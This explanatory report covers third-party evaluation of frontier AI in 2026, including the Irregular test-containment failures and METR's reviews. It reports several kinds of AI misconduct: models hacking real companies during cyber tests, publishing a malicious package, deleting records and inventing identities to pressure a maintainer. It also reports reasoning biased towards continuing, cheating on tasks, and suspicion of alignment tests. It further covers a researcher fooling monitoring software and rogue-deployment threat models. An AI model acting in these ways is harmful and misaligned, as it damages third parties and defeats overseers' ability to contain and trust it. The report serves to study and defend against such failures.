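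In May 2026 OpenAI published its own advice, *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations*. Governments came last, in July, when the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science issued *Best Practice*, its guidance for outside evaluators. The network is made up of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union. *Best Practice* draws heavily on AI 800-2, a draft from NIST.

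### The four AI Assurance Levels

Brundage and colleagues grade audits by how much confidence they can support. Each of their four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) gives the auditor deeper access than the one before, and usually more time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three depths of access to a model. With black-box access, an evaluator can only send requests and read the replies, sometimes along with the model's written reasoning. Grey-box access adds a limited view of the model's internals, such as the probabilities it assigns to possible next words. White-box access gives a full view of the internals and lets the evaluator fine-tune the model.

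| Level | Duration | Main access | What the auditor could find | Rough cost | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | a few weeks to a few months | black-box access to several versions, some internal information | obvious dangers and glaring gaps in policy | $300,000–600,000 | already |
| AAL-2, moderate | months | grey-box access, test logs, safety documents, staff interviews | negligence, selective use of good results | $1 million or more | early to mid-2026 |
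| AAL-3, high | several years | white-box access, any system or decision | most concealment | several million dollars a year | possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | continuous | checks on the hardware itself, surprise inspections | deliberate, well-resourced deception | several million dollars a year | possibly late 2027 |

Suppose a company is secretly training a second, more dangerous model. An AAL-1 auditor accepts most of the company's statements without checking them and would miss it. An AAL-2 auditor checks samples of the company's records but assumes the company isn't actively lying, and would probably miss it too. An AAL-3 auditor tracks the company's use of computing power, which should reveal a large training run. An AAL-4 audit is meant to catch even a fairly small one.

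Current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. Even at AAL-1, the auditor sees some internal information and interviews key staff, but most evaluators at the end of 2025 had only the access that ordinary users have. Most of the security tests in system cards probably fall short of AAL-1, and nothing in OpenAI's account of Irregular's GPT-5 test suggests that Irregular saw internal information or interviewed key staff. Short timelines are another problem, and Charnock and colleagues point out that Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week to evaluate Claude Sonnet 4.5.

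Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all advanced AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Apollo's four-month pilot inside OpenAI is long enough for AAL-2, but an AAL-2 auditor interviews staff from across the company, and OpenAI restricts whom Apollo can talk to.

The levels also reflect a wider doubt about testing single models. A finding can be right about one model and still mislead people about the company, which the paper calls an "abstraction error". For example, an evaluator might correctly find that a public model is well protected, but the developer might be running a riskier one internally. Or the public service might be secure while the stored weights are easy to steal, so a thief could run the model without the safeguards.

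### What OpenAI asks evaluators to disclose

OpenAI's playbook is about test design and reporting. Its central point is that a score depends on the "harness", the software that gives a model its tools, keeps track of its progress and lets it retry failed steps. A model that fails a long hacking task in a simple harness may complete it in a better one. OpenAI therefore wants evaluators to begin by stating which of three claims they are testing, because each needs a different setup:

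- **The model has a certain ability:** the evaluator should use the strongest setup that a capable user would reasonably have.
- **One model is better than another:** the tasks, scoring and budget should be the same for both.
- **The safeguards hold:** the evaluator should mount the strongest attack that a realistic adversary could afford.

The evaluator should then describe the tasks, the exact system tested (including its tools and safeguards), and the budget in attempts, time, money and tokens (the small units of text that models process). It should also report how it tried to bring out the model's full ability and how it checked for anything that could distort the score.

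Token budgets and checks for cheating can change results substantially. When UK AISI gave models ten times as many tokens in a simulated network attack, performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest budget. The score at any one budget was therefore a lower bound on what the models could do. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take a person about 13 hours. Reviewers then found that the model had cheated on some of them, and without those successes the estimate fell to about 6 hours.

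Some problems don't show up in the score. To see whether GPT-5.5 would fail on purpose, Apollo Research told it, in effect, that doing well might stop its release. The model answered correctly, but in 52% of samples its reasoning showed clear signs that it suspected a test of its alignment. OpenAI wants evaluators to report both the correct answers and the signs of suspicion.

Following the playbook would add some details missing from OpenAI's own description of Irregular's GPT-5 test, such as the exact number of attempts, but not who chose the evaluator or what the evaluator earned.

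OpenAI also makes the disclosures "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Its 2025 contract terms require its approval for publication, so an evaluator working under them could follow the playbook only as far as OpenAI allowed. The Canadian government department ISED accepts in *What information should AI evaluators share?* that disclosure will vary because evaluators have different positions and interests.

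### Pay, publication and other terms compared

The documents differ most on the terms that decide how independent an evaluator can be:

| | Frontier Model Forum | Brundage and colleagues | OpenAI (playbook) | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client pay | no rule; wants sustainable funding | pay must not depend on results; no pay from the audited company at AAL-3 | no rule | no rule |
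| Publication rights | no rule | public summary that the auditor confirms is fair | no rule | no rule |
| Access | the minimum information necessary | increases with the assurance level | offers reasoning records where needed | no rule; evaluators record the settings used |
| Competence | expertise suited to the risk | accreditation, with specialist endorsements | no rule | no rule |
| Test environment | secure environments listed as future work | prevent leaks; keep the developer from watching tests | no rule | isolate tests; cut internet access unless essential |

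**Client pay.** Brundage and colleagues go furthest. They want auditors to keep assurance work strictly separate from consulting, which would affect Irregular because it also develops defences. They say lead auditors should own no shares in the company they audit, and people who move between developers and auditors should observe a cooling-off period. Auditors should also avoid relying on one client for much of their revenue. Other professions often set the limit at 10% or 15%. If a firm's clients all paid the same, it would need at least ten clients to meet a 10% limit and seven to meet a 15% limit. Brundage and colleagues accept that the limit might have to be higher for AI auditors because so few companies train the most advanced models.

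The strictest payment rule applies only from AAL-3, and audits at that level were not feasible when the paper appeared. An audited company could therefore pay for any audit that was feasible at the time. The paper describes client pay as a recurring problem in other industries and calls for progress towards alternatives by the end of 2026. AEF-1 requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence and bars pay that depends on results.

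**Publication.** The Frontier Model Forum favours comprehensive reporting but leaves rules for sharing findings to future work. Brundage and colleagues propose giving the full report to the developer's board and, in some cases, to regulators. The developer could correct factual errors and respond to the findings before publication, and its objections would go on record. Disputes over what to remove from the public version would go to arbitration.

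**Access and competence.** There are two main approaches to access. The Frontier Model Forum would give an assessor no more information than the job requires, while AEF-1 calls for "sufficient technical access" to assess whatever is under evaluation. Both could result in the same access, but the developer usually decides what is necessary. The forum also wants assessors to have relevant expertise but sets no test for it. Brundage and colleagues propose accreditation in tiers, with endorsements in subjects such as cybersecurity. Unaccredited people could still do limited technical work under an accredited lead auditor, which would help because the field has too few specialists.

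**The test environment.** The developers' report focuses mainly on protecting their secrets. It uses "security readiness" to mean that an assessor can handle confidential data safely. Brundage and colleagues share this concern and add that the developer shouldn't be able to watch the tests, since it could then train its models to pass them. MINT reports that AVERI has since tried this with Google DeepMind, whose researchers wrote that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts".

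The danger in the Irregular case was different because the models got out of the tests and into other people's systems. The international network's guidance comes closest to dealing with this. It recommends careful isolation and no internet access unless the test needs it, but its main reason is to stop models from looking up the answers. It gives no procedure for checking the isolation before a run starts.

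Brundage and colleagues worry that small auditors could face lawsuits out of proportion to their fees, and recommend some legal protection for good-faith work. They also warn against leaving neither the developer nor the auditor liable. That warning is reasonable because an evaluator's test could damage a third party's computers.

### Private methods in official guidance

The governments' guidance is useful for the tests it covers. For example, it asks evaluators to divide their questions into three sets: a handful for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for adjusting the prompts and settings, and 20–30% for the final score. Otherwise an evaluator may keep adjusting until the model does well on those particular questions, and overestimate its ability. The rule is awkward for small tests, because 36 challenges, the number Irregular used for GPT-5, would leave only 7 to 11 for the final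 score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science presents the percentages as a starting point, and notes that the absolute size of each set usually matters more.

But the guidance covers only automated tests that somebody else has already written. It excludes most of what Irregular does, because it leaves out attacks on safeguards, advice on building new tests, and agentic tests, in which the model uses tools to carry out long tasks.

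For agentic tests, the network refers readers to NIST AI 800-2, METR's example protocol and two research papers. For studies of whether AI helps people do something they couldn't manage with an internet search, it recommends a RAND document. The governments had not yet written their own detailed advice, so they pointed to existing documents, and this clearly brought private practice into an official text. Citing METR's protocol is much weaker than adopting it as a rule, but a new evaluator looking for an officially approved method would probably start there. The references do not include SOLVE, Irregular's difficulty scale.

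The network may cover these subjects later. UK AISI reports that members discussed the difficulties of evaluating agents at a meeting in Seoul. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* records that they had already published a list of agreed practices and open questions. UK AISI in turn influences private evaluators, because the guidance recommends its free testing software, Inspect, to them.

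A separate project, Evals-Consensus, has tried to get a wider group to agree by using the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their answers after seeing the group's. The *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) describes a preregistered plan to consult people from governance, policy, academia, industry and evaluation practice. By June the project had published a public statement of support and guidance on how to build, document, maintain and use evaluations and report their results, according to the *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026).

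*Evaluation Cards* (2026) includes a literature review that its researchers were using for a Delphi study, apparently the same one. They acknowledge that the review leaned towards highly cited work and may have neglected newer or marginal views. Two reviewers worked on each step to limit personal bias. Registering the plan in advance makes it harder for organisers to change the procedure once they see the answers. Still, agreement among experts shows only that a practice is widely acceptable, and a panel may find it easier to agree on good documentation than on who should pay.

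### Developers as authors of the rules

Developers are helping to write the rules for their own evaluators, both in the two documents they published and through work with other organizations. In September 2025 the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025) gave NIST the consensus views of the Forum's member companies on a standard for AI testing. OpenAI has helped found the Appia Foundation, which will turn international standards into practical criteria for assessing AI. It also takes part in the international standards committee on AI and a consortium led by NIST, according to OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI*. On the same page, OpenAI presents its testing practices as a foundation for standards.

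Stanford HAI reported the complaint that companies grade their own tests. Outside evaluation is supposed to answer that complaint, but it does so less well if the companies also decide what counts as a good outside evaluation. It is particularly concerning that neither of the developers' documents gives evaluators a right to publish or limits client pay, because those are the terms that could hurt developers most. Abdu and Jacobs (2026) make the related criticism in *The Standards Metaphor* that talk of "standards" in AI can obscure important policy decisions.

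In the playbook, OpenAI also asks evaluators to run its models at least once through Codex, its coding agent, and suggests the open-source version as a common harness for comparing different companies' models. The request makes sense because many users will reach the models through Codex. Using Codex as the common harness is more questionable, because a harness built by one company may suit its own models best. There is no evidence that Codex distorts comparisons, and OpenAI also allows for using several harnesses.

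The developers reply that they are sharing experience. The Frontier Model Forum presents its report as a description of current and emerging practice, since no prescribed standards existed, and invites comments. OpenAI offers the playbook as lessons that might inform standards. This is a fair defence of publishing the documents, but a weaker reason not to worry about their influence, because a description of companies' existing practice can easily become the default when nobody has written anything else.

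A better argument is that developers know things about their models that outsiders need. OpenAI found that GPT-5.5 did better at long hacking tasks when the harness condensed earlier material to keep the important parts available. An evaluator who didn't know this would have underestimated the danger. Much of the playbook also recommends stronger setups and larger budgets, which a company that wanted easy evaluations would be unlikely to request. The technical advice therefore deserves to be taken seriously. This argument doesn't extend to pay or publication, where developers have no special knowledge but do have an obvious interest.

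Evaluators have interests too, and a standard they wrote alone might favour expensive audits or keep out new competitors. Brundage and colleagues suggest that a nonprofit body write standards for auditors, with government giving final approval. To prevent either industry from capturing the body, many of its board members would come from outside both AI and auditing. Several governments would have the power to appoint and remove them, so that no single government could control the body.

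## The misconfigured Irregular tests of 2026 and their disclosure

In July 2026, governments issued guidance advising evaluators to isolate automated tests, but did not say how to check the isolation before a run. That month, Anthropic discovered that its models had broken into real organisations during hacking tests that Irregular had built. OpenAI, Meta and Google later disclosed breaches from Irregular's tests too. In each case, the model was supposed to attack a simulation, but the test environment had a live internet connection.

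### How the breaches happened

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) is the most detailed early account of the tests. Each was a capture-the-flag challenge in a fictional setting. Anthropic told Claude in the prompt that the environment was a simulation without internet access, but did not limit where it could look for the flag. The internet connection was in fact open, and Claude mostly treated the real systems it reached as part of the exercise.

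In one scenario, Irregular had given its fictional company a name that matched a real company's web domain. In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, found the real company online and attacked it instead. It took login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data.

In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package on PyPI, a public site where programmers download code. The package was available for about an hour and ran on 15 real systems. One belonged to a security company, and Claude used credentials from it to get further into that company's infrastructure. In a third scenario, an internal research model that couldn't reach its target scanned about 9,000 others and broke into one company's application. The methods were mostly basic, such as exploiting weak passwords.

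In a follow-up that September, Anthropic added a fourth incident, from January 2026, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into third parties' systems. It also reported that Opus 4.7 had deleted some of its victim's records, which Anthropic hadn't mentioned in July.

Anthropic and Irregular shared the work on Anthropic's tests, although press reports tend to describe all of the tests as Irregular's. Irregular built the environment and chose the fictional company's name. Anthropic wrote the prompt, so the false statement that Claude had no internet access was Anthropic's, though Anthropic believed it was true. Anthropic also held the transcripts and stopped the tests before telling Irregular about the problem. It counts the tests among the evaluations "we regularly run before release".

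Irregular had a larger role in the other cases. OpenAI (2026) wrote that Irregular was running the tests of OpenAI's models. Sabin (2026) reported that Google's breaches happened in a test Irregular was operating. Meta called Irregular a contractor that was helping to run its tests (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

Explanations of why the connection was open differ slightly. Anthropic blamed a misconfiguration and a "misunderstanding" between the two companies. A source told Sabin that the developers and Irregular hadn't fully agreed on procedures and safeguards for tests that typically used the internet. In November, Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said the isolation controls had not been configured, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access*.

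These accounts could all be true, but they imply different shares of blame. If Irregular had agreed to seal the environment and forgot, it was mainly at fault. If nobody had settled whether to seal it, the developers were also at fault for not asking. Anthropic accepted part of the responsibility, writing that either company could have checked the connections beforehand, watched the logs during the tests or read the transcripts more thoroughly afterwards.

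In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models' alignment. By September it had changed its mind, finding that the models had shown recklessness in pursuit of the task and "biased reasoning", in which they interpreted evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed it was part of the exercise. When researchers replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run with stronger hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked them and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

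Anthropic still believes that the incidents wouldn't have happened in a properly sealed environment. So the misconfiguration was decisive, but the damage also depended on how the models behaved once the connection was open. An evaluator can't rely on a model to behave well before testing is finished.

### The order of events

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| January | An early Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into third parties' systems |
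| April | The earliest of Anthropic's other incidents |
| May | Google's Gemini breaks into three companies' systems |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses a separate break-in at Hugging Face, which prompts Anthropic to review its own tests |
| 23–24 July | Anthropic begins its review, stops its cyber tests and finds three incidents |
| 27 July | Anthropic notifies Irregular and the affected organisations |
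| 29 July | Irregular notifies OpenAI |
| 30 July | Anthropic publishes its account |
| 4 August | OpenAI publishes its account |
| First week of August | Meta confirms an incident |
| Later in August | Irregular publishes its findings |
| September | Anthropic discloses its fourth incident |
| 18 September | Google confirms three incidents after a report in the Wall Street Journal |

Irregular told Sabin that it had notified the relevant developers in late July. Constantin took this to mean that Irregular had informed all four, but Anthropic found its own incidents and informed Irregular. The dates suggest that Irregular then searched its records and found the OpenAI breach within two days. Such a quick find suggests that the evidence was already in the logs and nobody had looked for it.

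Anthropic's timing is also open to question, because it had identified all three incidents by Friday 24 July but didn't tell Irregular until Monday. Other developers' models may have been running in Irregular's environment that weekend, although there is no evidence that another breach occurred then.

Google took the longest to disclose the incidents publicly. If Irregular informed Google in late July, about seven weeks passed before the company confirmed them, and only after the press had reported them. The victims may have learned sooner. Heather Adkins, a vice president of security engineering at Google, said her team had contacted them, but she gave no date in her statement.

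### What each developer disclosed

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Meta | Google |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 4, in 7 runs | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Who was harmed | the company with the matching name, a security company, a third company, and third parties in the January incident | the owner of one website | one company | three companies |
| Who detected it | Anthropic | Irregular | unclear | unclear |
| Who heard about it before the public | Irregular, PyPI and the affected parties | OpenAI and the affected parties | Meta and, according to Irregular, the affected party | Google and the affected companies |

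The developers' counts add up to nine incidents, but the number of victims may be different. It could be lower because all four developers described a test in which the fictional company had the same name as a real one, and Irregular has confirmed that several customers' models attacked the same domain. All four counts may therefore include the same company. The number of victims could also be higher, because Claude's package ran on 15 systems and Anthropic has described the consequences for only one of their owners.

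The victims seem to have noticed very little. Anthropic had reached two of its first three by 30 July, and neither had detected the intrusion. These breaches might never have been discovered without the developers' and Irregular's own searches.

The harm to the victims of other developers' models is harder to judge. OpenAI's model exploited a real website, then operated the site with credentials it had found. OpenAI reported no known impact beyond the site's own data, but this finding came from an investigation by Irregular, the company that had left the connection open. Google's model guessed passwords in one case and used credentials from a public repository in the other two. *Gemini hacked multiple companies in cybersecurity test gone awry* (Kerns, 2026) reports that the model stopped when it identified the companies as real, and that it retrieved no information.

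Meta disclosed the least. In August, Frenkel reported in the New York Times article *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* that Meta had promised a full retrospective once it had all the facts. The article is the newspaper's main piece on Irregular, but it mistakenly presents the Hugging Face break-in as one of Irregular's tests. OpenAI had already said that the break-in was separate from those tests.

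Anthropic's disclosure was the most thorough, but its first count was wrong. It had searched 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. The search relied on an AI agent and missed a set of transcripts that included the January incident. Staff came across the set in August while gathering material for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access, had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged, and found no further cases as serious as the four it already knew about.

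One company that searched for breaches and published its findings still missed a quarter of the breaches at first. OpenAI reported one breach but did not say how many runs it or Irregular had searched, so readers have less reason to treat that count as final.

### The dispute over Irregular's account

In early August, Irregular's spokesperson declined to tell Martin whether other clients were affected, but described the three developers' incidents as "the exact same evaluation-environment issue". Irregular published its findings later that month in *Addressing Recent Incidents*.

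Irregular wrote that the problem came from "a single evaluation scenario" and that the developers' disclosures did not concern materially separate incidents. In it, a model helps a malicious employee access sensitive data in a medium-sized company's database. The model received the fictional company's name and the target's internal addresses. In the vast majority of runs it stayed inside the simulation, but in "a handful" it targeted the real domain. Irregular did not give the number of incidents, affected customers or harmed organisations.

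The claim about a single scenario conflicts with Anthropic's report, which says that each of its first three incidents involved a different scenario. Irregular discussed the matching name at length but left out the malicious package and the scan of 9,000 targets. Irregular is right that there was one root cause if a single fault exposed several scenarios to the internet, which may well have happened. But one cause can lead to many break-ins, and the harm to each victim's data is a separate concern.

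Alan Woodward, a computer scientist at the University of Surrey, made this point in The Record's *Irregular faces criticism over ‘spin’ in AI hacking postmortem*. He also thought that Irregular contradicted itself by describing one issue and then referring to many incidents at multiple organisations. This second criticism is weaker, because Irregular was apparently referring to the summer's incidents across the industry, some of which were unrelated to its tests.

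Woodward found three explanations for the matching name: human oversight, a domain too obscure for the initial check to catch, and new domains appearing after a test is designed. He argued that only one can have been the actual cause, and that Irregular's promise to keep rechecking names directly addresses only the last. A better recheck might also catch a name that the first check missed, but Irregular could have settled the question by stating when the real domain was registered.

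Woodward complained that "nothing in the post is falsifiable by an outside reader". This is slightly too strong, because readers can compare the post's single-scenario claim with Anthropic's report. But it is true of most of the post, which has no dates for the breaches, no named people responsible for the fixes and no criteria for judging whether the fixes have worked.

Irregular gave one figure, writing that incidents occurred in fewer than 1 in 10,000 advanced simulations. Anthropic's original figures, six runs out of 141,006, give a rate of about 1 in 23,500. Neither figure measures how often a model attacked a real target when it was working in a faulty environment, which would be the most useful rate to know. The overall rate might be low because the models rarely attacked real targets, or only because most of the simulations counted were configured correctly.

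Irregular also wrote in the post's opening summary that it had timed the post to follow public comments from "all relevant customers". Google, the fourth customer affected, didn't comment publicly on its breaches until several weeks later. Further down, Irregular wrote that it had waited for "some of the relevant parties", which is more accurate. A reader of the summary would reasonably have concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were the only developers involved. If Irregular told Google in late July, as its later statement implies, it already knew that Google was involved too.

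Irregular's contract may have required it to protect Google's confidentiality, but it could have written that another customer was affected without naming Google. The relationship was also already public, since Globes had listed Google among the firm's users on 11 August in *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines* (2026).

Some of the criticism was unfair. The Record wrote that Irregular's post did not say whether the firm had notified affected third parties, but Irregular wrote that it had ensured they were notified. The post's statement that no customer's systems were breached is probably also true, but the customers are the AI developers, not the companies that the models hacked. Woodward thought the statement's placement could mislead readers about this.

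### Irregular's defence and its remedies

Irregular's main defence is that realistic tests are hard to contain. Real attackers use the internet, so a test without it may underestimate what a model could do. The firm typically has 48 to 72 hours to run thousands of simulations or more on several models. The models are supposed to be hacking, so ordinary monitoring software flags almost everything they do. The breaches usually came late in a simulation, often after hundreds of turns.

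These difficulties are real, and developers share the blame for some of them if they give an outside evaluator only two or three days. Irregular has roughly 45 employees, according to Frenkel, and they could not read every step of thousands of long runs in that time. But a connection test before each run would have shown whether the machines could reach the internet, without anyone reading the transcripts. Matthew Mittelsteadt of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy described such precautions as "basic control measures" in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026).

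Justin Elze, chief technology officer of the security consultancy TrustedSec, told The Record that Irregular should have solved its monitoring problem before offering tests to customers. This seems right for the simpler precautions, but less convincing for detecting subtle misbehaviour among thousands of legitimate attacks, which Anthropic also struggled to do. One type of monitor that Anthropic tried afterwards would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to classify the targets as simulated.

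Irregular has been less consistent about how much the models were to blame. In its post, it argued that the incident showed nothing particularly notable about any model, since the real domain was poorly secured and most advanced models could have broken into it. But Lahav told Frenkel that the models had made the error worse by acting in powerful and unexpected ways. Anthropic's later analysis supports Lahav's account more than the post's, at least for Mythos 5.

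The firm says that it disabled the affected evaluation, reviewed the relevant logs and added safeguards. It has also promised:

- a clearer process for agreeing each test's setup with the customer
- a fresh check before each run that fictional names don't match real ones
- much more manual review of what models do during tests
- an internal team to challenge the firm's own assumptions about containment
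- a white paper on running cyber tests securely

Semafor, citing one person familiar with the matter, reported that Irregular went further in practice and cut off internet access for all the models it tests until it has a new process for containing them. Lahav said in November that the firm had corrected the original error on the same day. He presumably meant the day it was discovered, about six months after the January breach.

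The white paper matters most for Irregular's standing as a standard-setter. OpenAI said in August it would take part, and Irregular told reporters the paper would set out best practices for the field. By early December there was no public sign of it. Irregular may be taking its time because the subject is difficult, but other organisations have published rules in the meantime.

### The British institute's failure

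The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) also had a containment failure in the same week that Anthropic was reviewing its transcripts. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran a cyber challenge 122 times on seven models. In 10 of those runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

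In the worst case, an agent tried to slip malicious code into a public software project and invented several identities to pressure the project's maintainer to approve it. The maintainer refused. The institute found that none of the actions had caused real-world harm, but admitted that several had come close and that avoiding harm had depended on people being alert.

Unlike Irregular, the institute had switched on internet access deliberately. It had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and hadn't revisited that judgement quickly enough. According to OpenAI, the prompt listed the networks the agents could attack and some that were off limits, but it didn't explain how they could use the internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the challenge appear to have no legitimate solution. The institute had no dedicated live monitoring for the tests, and its general security monitoring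 flagged the behaviour on 28 July, three days after it began.

| | Irregular's tests | AI Security Institute's test |
|---|---|---|
| Internet access | unintended | intended |
| First detected by | Anthropic, a customer | the institute's own security team |
| Time from first known breach to detection | about six months | three days |
| Confirmed harm to outsiders | yes | none found |
| Total number of incidents published | no | yes |
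| Models named by the evaluator | no | yes |

A government body with no customers also failed to contain its tests, so it is hard to blame Irregular's failure on its being a private company. Both organisations underestimated what newer models would do with an internet connection, and neither was watching closely enough. Private ownership may still have made the failure worse, for example through pressure to work quickly for clients, but there is no direct evidence of this.

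The difference in reporting is much clearer. The institute published its account on 4 August, a week after the alarm, and broke the 122 runs down by model. Mythos 5 misbehaved in 9 of its 43 runs, or about 21%, and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35, or about 3%. Irregular's post doesn't include enough information to calculate comparable rates. The institute also searched about 40,000 old transcripts for similar behaviour, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

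The institute's report includes some self-praise, presenting the episode as the kind of behaviour the institute exists to uncover, much as Irregular wrote that its incidents showed the need for rigorous testing. The institute's episode was also easier to report, because its agents' most serious attempts had failed. But the institute admitted specific errors and published numbers that allow readers to discount the flattering parts.

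Private status doesn't fully explain the difference in openness either. Anthropic is also private, but it published counts, models and dates, and later corrected its own account. Irregular's position as a supplier probably matters more. Its incidents were also its customers' incidents, and a full account would have revealed facts about Google that Google had not yet disclosed. The British institute named Anthropic's and OpenAI's models in its report, and it had told OpenAI only the day before.

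### One supplier for four developers

Constantin saw the episode more as a failure of supplier management than as four separate stories about dangerous models. The Next Web's *Three labs, three breaches, one vendor* (2026) described a "single point of failure" in how developers test their models.

When developers share a supplier, problems are less frequent but affect more developers at once. Suppose each supplier has a 10% chance of a serious fault in a given year. If four developers use four unrelated suppliers, there is a 34% chance that at least one developer has a problem, but only a 1 in 10,000 chance that all four do. If they share one supplier, the chance of a problem falls to 10%, but any problem affects all four. The average number of developers with a problem is 0.4 a year in both cases.

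When the breaches came to light, Irregular paused the affected evaluations and Anthropic paused all outside cyber tests of its unreleased models. If every developer depends on one firm, they may all lose their outside tester at once, which is worse in some ways than losing testers at different times. Few other firms have the skills to step in, so the developers would have to delay their releases or go ahead with less testing.

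The test scores may also be inaccurate. In the four Opus 4.7 runs, the model had difficulty reaching the simulated target and went elsewhere. A run like that could count as a failure even though the model had shown it could break into a real company. Anthropic didn't say in July whether it had corrected any scores. Other developers' scores from the same scenario could be too low for the same reason.

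Sharing a supplier also has advantages, because the supplier can fix a fault once for everyone and a warning from one customer can protect the rest. This partly worked in July, when Irregular alerted OpenAI two days after hearing from Anthropic. A firm that tests many models also gains experience that newcomers lack, so replacing Irregular with four inexperienced evaluators could easily lead to more breaches.

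The public gets little of this benefit if the supplier keeps quiet. Each developer can see only its own runs, so only Irregular, which can see them all, could have given the total. Outsiders had to assemble it from four companies' announcements over seven weeks, and still don't know how many organisations the models broke into. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta would not tell Martin whether law enforcement had contacted them or whether any victims were considering legal action.

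Developers have since begun to set conditions for their evaluators. OpenAI said it would review how it agrees on scope, internet access, monitoring and notification with outside testers. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) went further and published practices that it has asked every organisation to commit to if it tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards. By default, the test environment should have no internet access, and the evaluator should verify this before every evaluation. The evaluator should also:

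- have the model try to escape from the environment, under close supervision, before the real tests begin
- confirm that each challenge has a solution, because models that can't complete a task often look for targets elsewhere
- state which targets and actions are allowed, and phrase the limits as instructions ("You should not access the internet") instead of descriptions ("You do not have internet access")
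- monitor the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic during the run, and end the run if the model goes out of bounds

These rules closely address what went wrong, and the check before each evaluation fills the gap in the governments' guidance. Anthropic says it now follows the rules itself. It had more to correct than the prompt. It admitted that it had generally reviewed only a sample of evaluation transcripts after the fact and that its security work had missed third-party evaluations "above all".

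Anthropic resumed outside cyber tests with the practices in place, but did not explain in its post how it will verify that evaluators follow them. The wording also seems broad enough to cover the British institute when it tests unreleased Claude models, so Anthropic may now be setting safety conditions for a government body that examines it. Irregular had hoped to write the security standards for advanced AI, but one of its customers was first to publish on how to contain Irregular's own tests.

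## METR: outside review without developers' payment

Unlike Irregular, which tests its own clients' models, METR takes no payment from the developers it assesses. Its work in 2026 shows roughly how much independence an evaluator gains by refusing payment.

### METR's funding rules

METR is funded mainly by donations, but it can't accept any given or directed by employees of the companies that build the most advanced models. In an earlier fundraising appeal, it was open to gifts from developers' staff if the donors weren't senior decision-makers and the gifts made up less than half of its funding. That limit was high for an organisation that offers independence, so the ban fixed a real weakness in the earlier policy.

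METR's donors include foundations such as the Pew Charitable Trusts, Schmidt Sciences and the Packard Foundation, individuals from the trading firm Jane Street, and the UK's AI Security Institute. Its first large grant came through the Audacious Project, a funding initiative housed at the conference organisation TED. According to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024), the grant gave METR about $17 million of the $38 million for a joint project with RAND on testing for dangerous capabilities. METR's *Updates* reports about $71 million in commitments over the six months to August 2026.

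Developers let METR use their models for free, for research and engineering as well as evaluations. Several have continued to do so when METR wasn't evaluating anything for them.

METR's policy is to reduce conflicts of interest where it can and disclose the rest in the assessments they affect. It accepts that developers will censor some evidence, and insists mainly that readers know about it. Under the approach to transparency it set out in October 2026, METR can say whether a developer removed anything from a report and whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material.

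### The Frontier Risk Report

In May 2026 METR published its first Frontier Risk Report, a pilot assessment of what AI agents might do inside the companies that build them. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models and to non-public information, such as how staff used those models. METR could also read the models' written reasoning.

The main danger it considered was a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that agents plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small rogue deployment, but couldn't have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept one going if the company prioritised shutting it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

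Some of the evidence came from work that required more than access to a public model. A METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic playing the part of a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the company's monitoring software with modest effort. But the software would have caught the researcher almost immediately if it had been able to read the private notes used to plan the attacks, as it can read a model's reasoning. METR concluded that the same attacks would be very hard for current models.

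METR wrote a private report for each of the four companies, and the companies could then approve which non-public evidence METR made public, according to the announcement reposted in backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*. METR also made the companies hard to compare, telling readers that the monitoring systems varied in quality but not whose was worst.

This concession probably helped get four competitors to take part. Buck, who works at the AI safety group Redwood Research and wrote a post classifying outside risk assessments, argues that comparisons put useful pressure on companies but make sharing information riskier for them. An assessor that wants to inform people about the overall level of risk may reasonably give up the comparison, but the result is much less useful to a customer or regulator who needs to know which company to worry about.

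### The investigation of OpenAI's agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and data. OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. Two METR staff members and a Redwood researcher working for METR spent six days on OpenAI's premises. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), reconstructs what the agents did and why.

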